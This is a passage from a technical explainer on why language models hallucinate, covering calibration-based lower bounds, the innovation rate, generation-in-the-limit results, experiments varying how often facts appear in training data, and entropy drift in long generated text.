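where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the correct answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues' headline example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is an approximation, and the exact formula needs a lot of data to come close to it. Here are the limits for a singleton rate of 20% and a model with δ = 0, together with the upper limit that Theorem 2 gives for the best calibrated model:

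| Training examples | Minimum error rate | Upper limit for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90, so the formula gives no minimum. Corollary 1 gave 0.138 with that much data, but only because it assumed a million falsehoods per fact. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, its term 3R/γ would be 0.82 at the same failure probability, which is large enough to eliminate the minimum regardless of the amount of data. The corresponding term in Theorem 2 is 2/364, or about 0.005, so Theorem 2 is more useful for birthdays if the training set is large.

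The upper limit comes from a model that memorises every answer in its training data. When asked about a person whose answer it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Suppose that, in real text, half of the responses to questions about unseen people give the correct date and the rest are "I don't know". The calibrated model also abstains half the time, but nearly all the dates it gives are wrong.

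*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper and gives the same bound for arbitrary facts. It argues that developers could not prevent most hallucinations by removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions. A calibrated model would learn how often to abstain but would still have to guess on the remaining questions.

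### Testing the assumptions

A calibrated model must still state falsehoods when its training text contains many errors, as real text does. Nearly all statements that never occur in the source are still false, and the model still has to produce them at about the rate given by the missing mass. It will also repeat errors in the source, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with realistic data.

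Kalai and Vempala need independent samples to estimate the missing mass from facts seen once. If, for example, a second website copies every lunch post and the training data include both sites, no lunch occurs exactly once, so the monofact rate is zero, although the model has learned nothing new about unseen lunches. Removing duplicates can have the opposite effect, because a fact that many pages repeated may be left with a single copy. The central step of the proof still applies in both cases because it uses the missing mass itself. A developer who applies the theorem to a real corpus therefore needs to check how the text was copied and filtered before relying on a count of facts seen once.

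Real documents also tend to contain many facts. Kalai and Vempala's proof doesn't cover this case, and they concede that the minimum might be lower there. The 2025 framework counts a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, so longer responses are more likely to count as errors. If a biography contains ten rare details, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, it has an 89% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring degrees of error would be more natural.

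Regularity is the assumption most likely to fail, because few facts are completely arbitrary. People have favourite dishes and eat near where they work. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the term 3R/γ by a factor r, which reflects how much more likely the most probable unseen statement is than the average one. In the example with 10,000 statements, clues that make some statements ten times likelier than average raise the term only from 0.0003 to 0.003. A factor of 1,000 raises it to 0.3, which exceeds the monofact rate, so the theorem no longer gives a minimum. The theorem is therefore still useful when clues are weak, but not when they are strong, as with someone who eats the same lunch every day.

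In the original proof, a statement is a fact only if the source could produce it. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one about an obscure village. Kalai and Vempala state that they could allow true statements outside the source without changing their results, and the 2025 version does so. The choice makes little difference for lunches, because a random guess about a lunch is almost never true. It matters a great deal for statements that a model can work out, such as sums, but regularity already excludes those.

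The theorem's most important restriction is that it applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala write that it does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated to ordinary text because such text rarely consists of "I don't know". In practice the theorem mainly concerns base models, whose training favours calibration.

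The bound also gives a minimum miscalibration for a model that avoids falsehoods. In the example with 10,000 statements, a training method whose models make no false statements about lunches must, with 99% probability, produce a model with miscalibration of at least 0.138. But miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A model that gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it has no information about is severely miscalibrated and still wrong for 364 out of every 365 people.

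## Whether giving up calibration avoids the falsehoods

A miscalibrated model can avoid stating falsehoods, but for arbitrary facts it has to stop making new statements. Kalai and colleagues use their database system, which repeats stored answers and otherwise responds "I don't know", to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Das and Srivastava proved, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that a miscalibrated model almost certainly can't make new statements and still be truthful.

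### Innovation

Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as g(U), the probability that the model gives to the set U of statements absent from its training data. A model innovates if this rate is above zero. Unlike miscalibration, the innovation rate doesn't depend on the source's unknown frequencies, so a developer can estimate it by generating statements and finding the fraction that are not in the training data.

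The theory assumes that the training data contain only true statements, so every falsehood is an innovation. Das and Srivastava need two assumptions to show that innovation also leads to falsehoods. The first, sparsity, is that at most K statements are true, out of a far larger number of possible statements. The second, regularity, is that every unseen statement has the same probability q of being true.

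The expected number of true unseen statements is q|U|, which can't exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. The model therefore hallucinates with at least that probability.

"Hallucinates" has a weak meaning here, since any non-zero chance of stating a falsehood is enough. Ordinary language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so they meet this condition almost automatically. The rate of falsehoods is more informative. Each unseen statement is true with probability q, however often the model produces it, so the expected share of the model's output that is both new and true is q·g(U), or at most g(U)K/|U|. By Markov's inequality, the actual share exceeds 1/δ times that figure with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

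g(H) ≥ g(U)(1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where g(H) is the hallucination rate. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and one billion unseen ones, and δ is 0.01. Then K/(δ|U|) is 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000,000,000), or 0.0001. With 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. If 5% of its output is new, its hallucination rate is at least 4.9995%.

The guarantee gets weaker if we demand more certainty, because a model might put all its new output on one guess that happens to be true. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with probability at least 1 − K/|U| (99.9999% in the example), at least 1/(K + 1) of the new output is false. If no unseen statement receives more than that share, the true ones, of which there are at most K, make up at most K/(K + 1) of the new output. If one statement receives more, it is almost certainly false.

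### From calibration to new statements

A calibrated model must sometimes make new statements if the source contains a fact missing from the training data, because it gives that fact a probability equal to its group's average frequency, which is above zero. Calibration is therefore one reason a model makes new statements, but under these assumptions most new statements are false, whatever the reason for making them.

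Suppose the missing mass is 20%. Each of the four models in the table picks a random unseen statement some of the time and a random fact from the training data the rest of the time. The third column gives Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, without its small error terms.

| New statements | Miscalibration | Minimum given by Kalai and Vempala | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | none | 0% |
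| 5% | 0.15 | 5% | about 5% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 20% | about 20% |
| 60% | 0.40 | none | about 60% |

Two of the miscalibrated models generate fewer false statements than the calibrated one, and the third generates three times as many. The share of false statements follows the innovation rate in every row.

This result is compatible with the claim of Kalai and colleagues. Their system's database never innovates, provided that "I don't know" counts as a valid response. Its calculator can produce new truths, but only sums, which regularity already excludes. Das and Srivastava rule out only a model that correctly states new arbitrary facts, which Kalai and colleagues never proposed.

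Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This is true for a given innovation rate, since their bound doesn't depend on the size of the training set. However, more data can leave fewer facts unseen, and a calibrated model then needs to innovate less. Their results also guarantee only a small amount of innovation. The innovation rate must be at least the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration. With a missing mass of 20% and 1,000 true statements, that minimum is only 0.02% for a calibrated model, far below the roughly 20% that follows from Kalai and Vempala's additional assumption about frequencies.

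Innovation is also harder to define for ordinary prose. A sentence that repeats a known fact in new words is absent from the training data, but it isn't a new claim. Das and Srivastava suggest counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far enough from that of every training statement.

### Valid output and broad output

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) leaves out probabilities and studies whether a generator can keep producing new statements and eventually stop making errors. It models this as a game in which an adversary chooses a target language, which is an infinite set of valid strings, from a numbered and possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary reveals the valid strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal each one. After each string, the algorithm outputs one that the adversary has not yet revealed. The algorithm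 can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is the target and isn't told whether its outputs are valid. The algorithm generates in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for every such list. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the target from valid examples, even for quite simple lists.

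Arithmetic progressions show the difference. Suppose each candidate is a set of evenly spaced integers that extends upwards forever, either from a starting point or in both directions. After the adversary reveals 3 and 7, the target could be all the integers, all the odd numbers, or every fourth number from 3 upwards. But 11 belongs to every remaining candidate, because the gap of 4 must be a multiple of the spacing. The algorithm can go on forever without an error, and without knowing the target, by adding this gap to the largest number revealed so far. It will never output −1, though, which belongs to only some of the remaining candidates.

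An algorithm that is cautious in this way may cover very little of the target. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) say that a generator has breadth if it can produce every valid string that is not in its training data. They study both random and adversarial training examples. They prove that if no algorithm can identify the target from a given list, then no generator in a large class, which includes every model that writes one token at a time, can reliably achieve both validity and breadth for that list. They argue that if such a generator achieved both, its possible outputs would be exactly the valid strings, so an algorithm could identify the target by checking candidates against those outputs. They report that later work extended the impossibility to all generators, under a slightly different condition on the list.

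Weaker versions of full breadth are possible. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings in a fixed order and measured the share of the target that a generator eventually produces. They found an algorithm that always produces a positive share and later raised the guarantee to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them.

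A generator can cover a good share of its target overall and still leave large gaps, such as a neglected topic or style. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists, every eventually valid generator must leave "sparse holes", arbitrarily large regions of the target that are almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) calculates the best possible local coverage when strings lie along a line. It also shows that when strings vary in two or more dimensions, the best generator for one possible target may have to cover another less well, so a designer has to decide which targets matter most.

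Allowing a generator to make errors doesn't always let it cover more of the target language. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make errors forever, up to a fixed share of its outputs. They construct an uncountable collection of languages for which a generator can eventually avoid all errors but can never guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the target, however many errors it is allowed. For another uncountable collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid new string. This second case is closest to Das and Srivastava's, where the training data don't help in choosing an unseen statement.

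### Breadth without the right frequencies

Breadth is about which outputs a generator can produce, and generative calibration is about how often it produces them. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) describes an image generator that eventually produces every possible animal picture but makes 1,000 pictures of cats for each picture of another species. This generator has breadth, but its frequencies may be far from those of its training data. An exactly calibrated model, however, can produce everything its source can, because it gives each of the source's statements a probability above zero.

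Peale and colleagues propose an intermediate requirement. At every step, the probability that the generator produces a member of a group, such as cats, must be close to that group's share of the distinct examples seen so far. They prove that, for any numbered list of languages, a generator can meet this requirement and eventually stop making errors if there are finitely many groups and they don't overlap. Matching the shares of a few broad categories therefore doesn't force a model to keep stating falsehoods. But this is much easier than matching the frequency of each fact, and it ignores how often each example occurs.

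### Inevitability for every computable model

Other researchers have argued from computability that every language model must hallucinate, calibrated or not. The best-known argument is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). As Kalavasis and colleagues describe it, a model hallucinates if it fails to identify a target function, and there are too many possible functions to list. Suppose a model has to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Whichever digit it predicts, some permitted sequence continues with the other, so every model fails on some sequence.

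Kalavasis and colleagues object that this definition of hallucination is much stronger than the usual one, which makes impossibility much easier to prove. The definition also explains why the database system isn't a counterexample, since "I don't know" is not a falsehood but doesn't give the next digit. The argument doesn't show how often a model will fail on the questions people ask. Suzuki and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Das and Srivastava cite, argue that hallucinations are inevitable in this sense but can be made statistically negligible.

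### When some unseen statements are more likely to be true

Das and Srivastava's result depends mainly on regularity. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates an unseen statement y, and q(y) the probability, given the training data, that y is true. The expected hallucination rate is the sum of g(y)(1 − q(y)) over all unseen statements. Regularity makes every q(y) equal and sparsity makes it tiny, so a model can't lower this rate by preferring some new statements to others. If q(y) varies, a model can make new statements that are mostly true by favouring the likelier ones. Suppose half of a model's new statements are sums, which it gets right 99% of the time, and half are random guesses about what strangers ate for lunch, which are almost always wrong. About 50.5% of its new statements will be false, but only 1% will be if it stops guessing about lunches.

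Das and Srivastava use the same factor r as Kalai and Vempala to allow for clues, which replaces K with rK in the bound. In the earlier example, with r = 1,000, there is still a 99% probability that at least 90% of new output is false. With r = 10,000, the bound no longer guarantees any false output.

Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before answering, gives the system access to more statements. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the training data and the searchable documents as one corpus. The system can then state many more facts without innovating, but the same bound applies to anything it states that is in neither source. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but note that it may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

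Feedback can do more, because it provides information about what is false. Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are compatible for every numbered list of languages if the training examples include invalid strings labelled as such. The algorithm picks the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually contradicts a label, so the algorithm settles on the target. In the progression example, learning that −1 is invalid rules out every candidate that contains −1, including the set of all integers and the set of all odd numbers. But this guarantee assumes that every possible string eventually receives a label. In one result surveyed in *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a finite amount of feedback adds nothing, while an infinite amount helps.

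A label is much less useful when facts are arbitrary. If a stranger could have eaten any of a million equally likely lunches, learning that one guess is wrong raises the chance of each remaining lunch from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,999. Such feedback can teach a model to stop guessing about strangers' lunches, but finding out what one stranger ate would take an enormous number of corrections.

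## Experiments that vary how often facts appear

In theory, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Miao and Kearns tested this by training models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared, then counting the models' false statements.

### Film facts and bigram models

Miao and Kearns first tested bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They sampled 10,000 film facts from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. The trained models generated new lists in the same format, and the researchers counted any list outside the full set of true facts as a hallucination. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

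Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate by giving each fact a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution and then sampling the training set from those copies. If the minimum is one copy, the probability that a fact has more than x copies is 1/x^γ, where γ sets the shape of the distribution. With γ = 1, a tenth of the facts have more than ten copies and a few have thousands, so the training set is mostly repeats. With γ = 4, only one fact in 10,000 has more than ten copies, and most of the facts in the training set appear once.

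Drawing the number of copies from a bell curve worked less well. In an earlier version of the paper, which took 5,000 samples from 20,000 facts, this method only produced monofact rates between about 70% and 90%. A bell curve gives most facts similar frequencies, and if all 20,000 facts were equally common, the monofact rate would be about e^−0.25, or 78%. Within this narrow range, the monofact rate correlated much more weakly with hallucination. The training sets behind the main result therefore differ in how much a few facts dominate, as well as in their monofact rates.

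This is a problem because a bigram model makes fewer errors when a few facts dominate, even if its training data contains every fact. Suppose the only films are *Dune: Part Two* (2024) and *Arrival* (2016), both science fiction films by Denis Villeneuve. A bigram model picks the year based only on the genre. If each film appears once in the training data, the model gives the wrong year half the time. If *Dune* appears 99 times and *Arrival* once, it gives the wrong year only about 2% of the time. Hallucination falls as the monofact rate falls from 100% to 1%, but both training sets contain every fact. The model makes errors because it can't connect a film with its year.

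Miao and Kearns found that higher-order n-gram models, which use more of the preceding items, generally hallucinated less. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with Miao and Kearns's 10,000 synthetic biographies, each consisting of a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. Models of order 4 and above rarely hallucinated, because they rarely wrote a biography that wasn't in the training data. Lower-order models hallucinated more often, even though they were trained on the same data, with the same monofact rate. The monofact rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem if the higher-order models are miscalibrated.

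The bigram results also loosely test the bound. With a monofact rate near 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% requires high miscalibration, about 0.5 or slightly less. Miao and Kearns did find lower miscalibration in models trained on data with lower monofact rates. However, they used the bound as a guide to what should happen and dropped its two smaller terms as negligible, though one of them is about 0.06 with 10,000 samples and 99% confidence. The theorem also gives only a minimum hallucination rate, so much higher rates would have satisfied it too.

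### Repeating some of the training examples

The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, so Miao and Kearns also miscalibrated their models on purpose. After training a bigram model, they selected some of the training examples and counted each a second time, adding one to the count of its first item and one to the count of each pair of neighbouring items. They then rescaled the counts into probabilities. The repeated examples are not new draws from the source, so they don't reduce the missing mass, and the original monofact rate is still the right estimate of it.

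In training sets of 5,000 examples, Miao and Kearns sharply raised miscalibration by repeating the first 312 (about 6%). As miscalibration rose, hallucination fell by up to half in the earlier version of the paper, and the effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. When they repeated more of the examples, miscalibration moved back towards its original level. Repeating all of them has no effect, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

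Repetition makes the model overconfident about the selected examples. Since the model's probabilities must sum to one, the extra probability on those examples comes from other statements, including the long tail of uncertain ones, which are mostly false.

Repetition also takes probability from true facts that were not repeated. If the two-film model was trained on each film once and its developer then repeats *Dune*, the overall hallucination rate, measured as the share of lists with the wrong year, falls from 50% to 44%. But the share of *Arrival* lists with the wrong year rises from 50% to 67%, because 2024 is now the model's most likely year for any science fiction film.

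Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 language models on synthetic biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Repeating about 5% of the examples reduced hallucination in T5-small by about 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50 false statements per 100 to 30. They report no loss of accuracy.

The effect depended on when the researchers repeated the examples. They recommend repeating them in the final stage of fine-tuning, but in the GPT-2 models late repetition increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and repeating examples both early and late made no difference. GPT-2's results may be the better guide to current chatbots, most of which share its basic design, whereas T5 uses a separate network to read its input. A developer would therefore have to test whether and when repetition helps a particular model.

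Miao and Kearns think the most serious risk is that a model will bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. Overproduction could even explain a lower hallucination rate. Suppose half of what a model writes without a prompt is false. If repeated true facts come to make up 40% of its output and the model is otherwise unchanged, its hallucination rate falls to 30%. That is also a 40% reduction, but the model is no more accurate about anything else. A developer can check for this by measuring the hallucination rate among statements that don't contain repeated facts.

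Miao and Kearns leave open whether carefully chosen examples would work better than random ones. They also don't know whether repetition would harm skills that depend on rules, such as adding numbers or counting letters, where memorising particular cases could get in the way.

### Estimating miscalibration from the training data

Miao and Kearns also give an empirical version of the bound that a developer can apply without knowing the source's frequencies. It replaces miscalibration with their KL-based substitute, which compares the share of training examples in each bin with the share of the model's output in that bin.

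By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. Suppose there are two bins, and the high-probability bin contains 60% of the training examples but 80% of the model's output. The total variation distance is then 0.2. The KL divergence from the training shares to the model's is about 0.105, so the inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.23 on the distance. Subtracting 0.23 instead of 0.2 from the monofact rate gives a slightly lower minimum for hallucination, so using the inequality does not overstate that minimum.

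Using the training sample in place of the source is riskier, because the model was fitted to that sample. For example, a program that only picks random lines from its training data matches the training frequencies exactly, so its KL divergence is zero. But if the missing mass is 20%, its true miscalibration is at least 0.2, because it never produces any of the missing facts. Subtracting only the KL-based score from a monofact rate of 20% would give a lower bound of 20% on the share of the program's output that is false, when none of it is. Developers should therefore be careful about using this substitute for a large model that has memorised much of its training data.

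### Customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested whether the innovation rate, the share of a model's output that isn't in its training data, could indicate how often it hallucinates. In their rerun with synthetic biographies, the two rates were exactly equal, which they say was predictable because the facts were arbitrary.

Das and Srivastava therefore tried customer reviews, where new text can be valid. They removed punctuation and capital letters from a public dataset of about 3,000 reviews and kept those of at most 20 words, which left 2,350 different reviews. They trained n-gram models of orders 2 to 7 on these and had each model generate many texts. A generated text counted as a hallucination if it couldn't pass as a review. They labelled about 900 texts by hand and also asked four language models to judge the texts. Whether judged by hand or by any of the four language models, the hallucination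 rate closely followed the innovation rate across the six n-gram models.

The result was similar when they judged novelty by meaning, counting a text as new only if a program that compares sentences scored its similarity to every training review below 0.95.

The experiment suggests that the relationship can hold even when some new statements are valid, but the use of n-gram models made this result likely. A high-order n-gram model mostly copies long stretches of its training text, while a low-order one joins short fragments into sentences that often make no sense, so it is unsurprising that less copying went with more failures. A modern language model can write any number of new reviews that read well, so its innovation rate could be near 100% while almost none of its output failed this test. The judges also decided only whether a text looked like a review, so a fluent review of a meal that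 nobody ate would pass. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether innovation tracks hallucination in modern models.

### Larger models and rare facts

In the earlier version of their paper, Miao and Kearns also tested a larger model, Google's Gemini. They gave it prompts containing invented statements about people who met to discuss secret messages found in caves, and had it generate more. When a few statements dominated the prompt, as in a Pareto distribution, hallucination rose as the monofact rate went from 10% to 90%. When the frequencies came from a bell curve, they found no relationship. The Pareto result is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small models, but Gemini only saw the statements in its prompt and wasn't trained on them.

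Other research on training has found that models learn rare facts less reliably. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that language models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they absorb them. *Memory Dial* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models recall frequent text more reliably than rare text, an effect that grows with model size. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews evidence that larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. The repetition that helped T5-small could therefore be unnecessary or excessive for a much larger model.

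Miao and Kearns argue that developers may be removing too many duplicates from training data. The studies reviewed in *FictionalQA* only partly support this argument. Models do better on knowledge tests about people and things that appear often in their training data, but too much repetition can harm performance, and careful deduplication often improves it. These findings are compatible if useful repetition comes from different texts that mention the same fact, since deleting identical copies of a web page leaves those other texts in place.

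*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* shows that miscalibration can also increase hallucination. It studies differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much a model can learn from any single example. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. For articles on recent AI topics, an automated fact-checker supported 37.7% of the claims from the model trained without privacy and 31.6% from the model with the strictest privacy setting. The private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, whereas repetition concentrates it. A developer who reduces calibration to avoid falsehoods therefore has to move probability towards known facts.

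In these experiments, private training hurt the learning of rare facts most. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and under the strictest privacy settings the models failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. Log loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits text, didn't reveal this damage. On science articles, private models often had a lower log loss than the model trained without privacy, even though more of what they wrote was false.

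Uzunoglu and colleagues examine whether facts that appear once can help a model make true statements it has never seen. They drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In their theory, the training data make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true, and scientific discoveries come from this group. If each such statement has a 10% to 30% chance of being true, then on average one to three of every ten that a model proposes should be discoveries, and the rest will be hallucinations. If a calibrated model has a monofact rate of 20% and all its new statements come from this group, 2% to 6% of its output should be discoveries, apart from small error terms. If half of its new statements are wild guesses instead, the minimum falls to 1%.

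To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families on data with different monofact rates. Some models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and others proposed changes to DNA sequences to produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that became available after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries in both fields, and differences in the diversity of the training data didn't explain this. The relationship weakened when models were trained repeatedly on the same data, which increased their calibration error. Repeating examples to suppress falsehoods could therefore also suppress true statements that nobody has yet made, which would matter much more for a model meant to suggest new materials than for one that writes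 biographies.

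## Why the entropy of generated text drifts upward

The experiments on rare facts used short statements, so an error in one statement had no effect on the next. When a language model writes a longer text, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, even if it is an error. A base model's predictions tend to become less certain as the text gets longer, and the text can become incoherent.

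Researchers detect this drift by comparing a model's entropy over its own text with its log loss on human text. The two averages are equal for a calibrated model, and researchers can also compare them at each position in a text. Braverman and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 and reported the averages as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of an average in nats, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Here are their results for four models, with the gap converted to nats:

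| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own text | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 (a Transformer) | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

LSTMs are an older type of neural network, and most current language models are Transformers. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on real text but the widest gap, so a model can predict human text well and still drift. Models trained on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but one LSTM and one Transformer learned from the same corpus. They had similar perplexities on real text, yet the Transformer's gap was less than half the LSTM's.

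Braverman and colleagues had each model continue real passages from more than 100 random starting points. They averaged the entropy of the 700th generated word over more than 500 continuations. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training text, so they tested that model on articles from *The New York Times*. They plotted entropy over time for two models, and in both it started near the log loss and rose quickly.

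### How small errors build up

A model learns to predict each token from real text, but during generation it predicts from text that it partly wrote itself, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In an unfamiliar context, the model spreads its probability over more tokens, which makes another odd token more likely. It can also repeat a particular error. In a passage about Antarctica that Cao and colleagues published, Qwen2.5-14B gave a temperature increase as "1iq Celsius" and later in the same sentence wrote ".1 iqC warming".

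*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared the average entropy of four models' next-token predictions with their log loss, using only real text as context. The two averages agreed for three models, but the entropy of Alibaba's Qwen3 was lower than its log loss. None of the models was noticeably too uncertain when given real text, so the upward drift probably comes from the models' own output.

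Braverman and colleagues worked out how large the gap can get when each single prediction is very accurate. Let T be the number of words in a text, M the size of the vocabulary, and ε the model's excess log loss per word, meaning the amount by which its log loss exceeds the entropy of real text. They first mix in a little of the uniform distribution, so that no text has a vanishingly small probability. The gap per word between entropy and log loss is then at most

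√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T).

The limit on the entropy gap grows with the square root of εT, where ε is the model's excess loss per word and T is the length of the text in words. Like the general bound for statistics, it is useless once ε is about 1/T, because it then exceeds log M, the highest possible entropy per word for a vocabulary of M words. For a text of 1,000 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats would require an excess loss of about 0.00000004 nats per word.

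A small prediction error can cause a large rise in entropy. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that follows the true distribution but has a 1/T chance, at each word, of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, this flaw adds at most about 0.001 nats per word to the model's loss on real text. In the text it generates, an average of about 37% of the words come after the switch. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per word, the generated text has about 5.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 360 instead of 20.

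Real models can recover from some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes a theory in which earlier errors add to later ones. A single wrong token ruins the rest if the output must match the right text exactly, but if only the meaning counts, it does lasting damage only when the model can no longer get back to the intended meaning. By this second standard, a misspelled word is usually harmless, but a wrong name in the first line of a biography may do lasting damage.

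An early error may degrade later text mainly through the words that soon follow it. For one of their LSTMs, Braverman and colleagues estimated how much information distant words add to a prediction when the recent words are known. Words more than five places back added at most 0.62 nats, and words more than 30 places back added at most 0.21.

### Raising the probability of whole texts to a power

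Braverman and colleagues proved that their correction for a chosen statistic can remove the gap without making the model worse at predicting real text. Here the statistic is the logarithm of a text's probability, so the correction raises the probability of each whole text to the power 1 + α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

At the α that gives the lowest log loss on real text, the original model's log-probability has the same average over texts generated by the corrected model as over real ones. The corrected model's log-probability for a text is (1 + α) times the original model's, minus a constant, so its averages over generated and real texts are also equal. Its entropy therefore equals its log loss on real text. That log loss is no higher than the original model's, because α = 0 would have left the model unchanged.

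With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an average gap of 0.95 nats per token, the general result for statistics guarantees a reduction in log loss of only about 0.004 nats over a whole text. Braverman and colleagues' theorem gives this reduction per word instead of over the whole text, but that can't be right. The model that switches to random words is only 0.001 nats per word worse than the true distribution, so no correction could reduce its loss by the 0.035 nats per word that their formula gives.

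The correction also cannot be computed exactly, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 words. Lowering the temperature is easy, but it has a different effect because it rescales the probabilities at each token separately.

Suppose a model starts a text with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations and B has only one. If we square the probabilities of whole texts, the ten texts that start with A total 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, and the one that starts with B gets 0.4² = 0.16. After rescaling, B has 82%. If we instead square the probabilities token by token, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, A has 69%. Raising whole-text probabilities to a power favours words that lead to predictable continuations, whereas a low temperature only favours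 words that are likely at the current step. *Power-SMC* (2026) cites a proof that the exact next-token probabilities under a whole-text power are low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a factor that depends on future continuations.

Braverman and colleagues therefore proposed looking one word ahead. For each candidate word, the program calculates how uncertain the model would be about the following word, then lowers the probability of candidates that lead to high uncertainty, using a single fitted parameter. For the LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, this reduced the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. If the starting point was the 93.1 in the table, the correction removed a little over half of the excess.

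The theorem behind this shortcut covers only the first generated word after real text, so it doesn't guarantee that the gap will close over a long text. Braverman and colleagues also judged a Transformer's corrected texts to be more concise and better organised. But they chose many of the openings because these had led the uncorrected model to write unusually long texts, so the examples may exaggerate the improvement.

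Researchers have since found ways to approximate the whole-text correction by sampling. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly picks a random point in the text, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the base model's probabilities. The expected number of generated tokens grows with the square of the text's length. With 16 blocks and ten rounds of revision per block, generating an 8,192-token response takes about 330,000 tokens in total.

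*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied these settings, with a power of 4, to a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on 30 problems from 2025 but stayed at 10% on 90 older ones. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetition is typical of text with too little entropy. A fixed power of 4 can lower entropy too far, which Braverman and colleagues' method prevents by fitting the power to real text.

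### Whether larger models drift less

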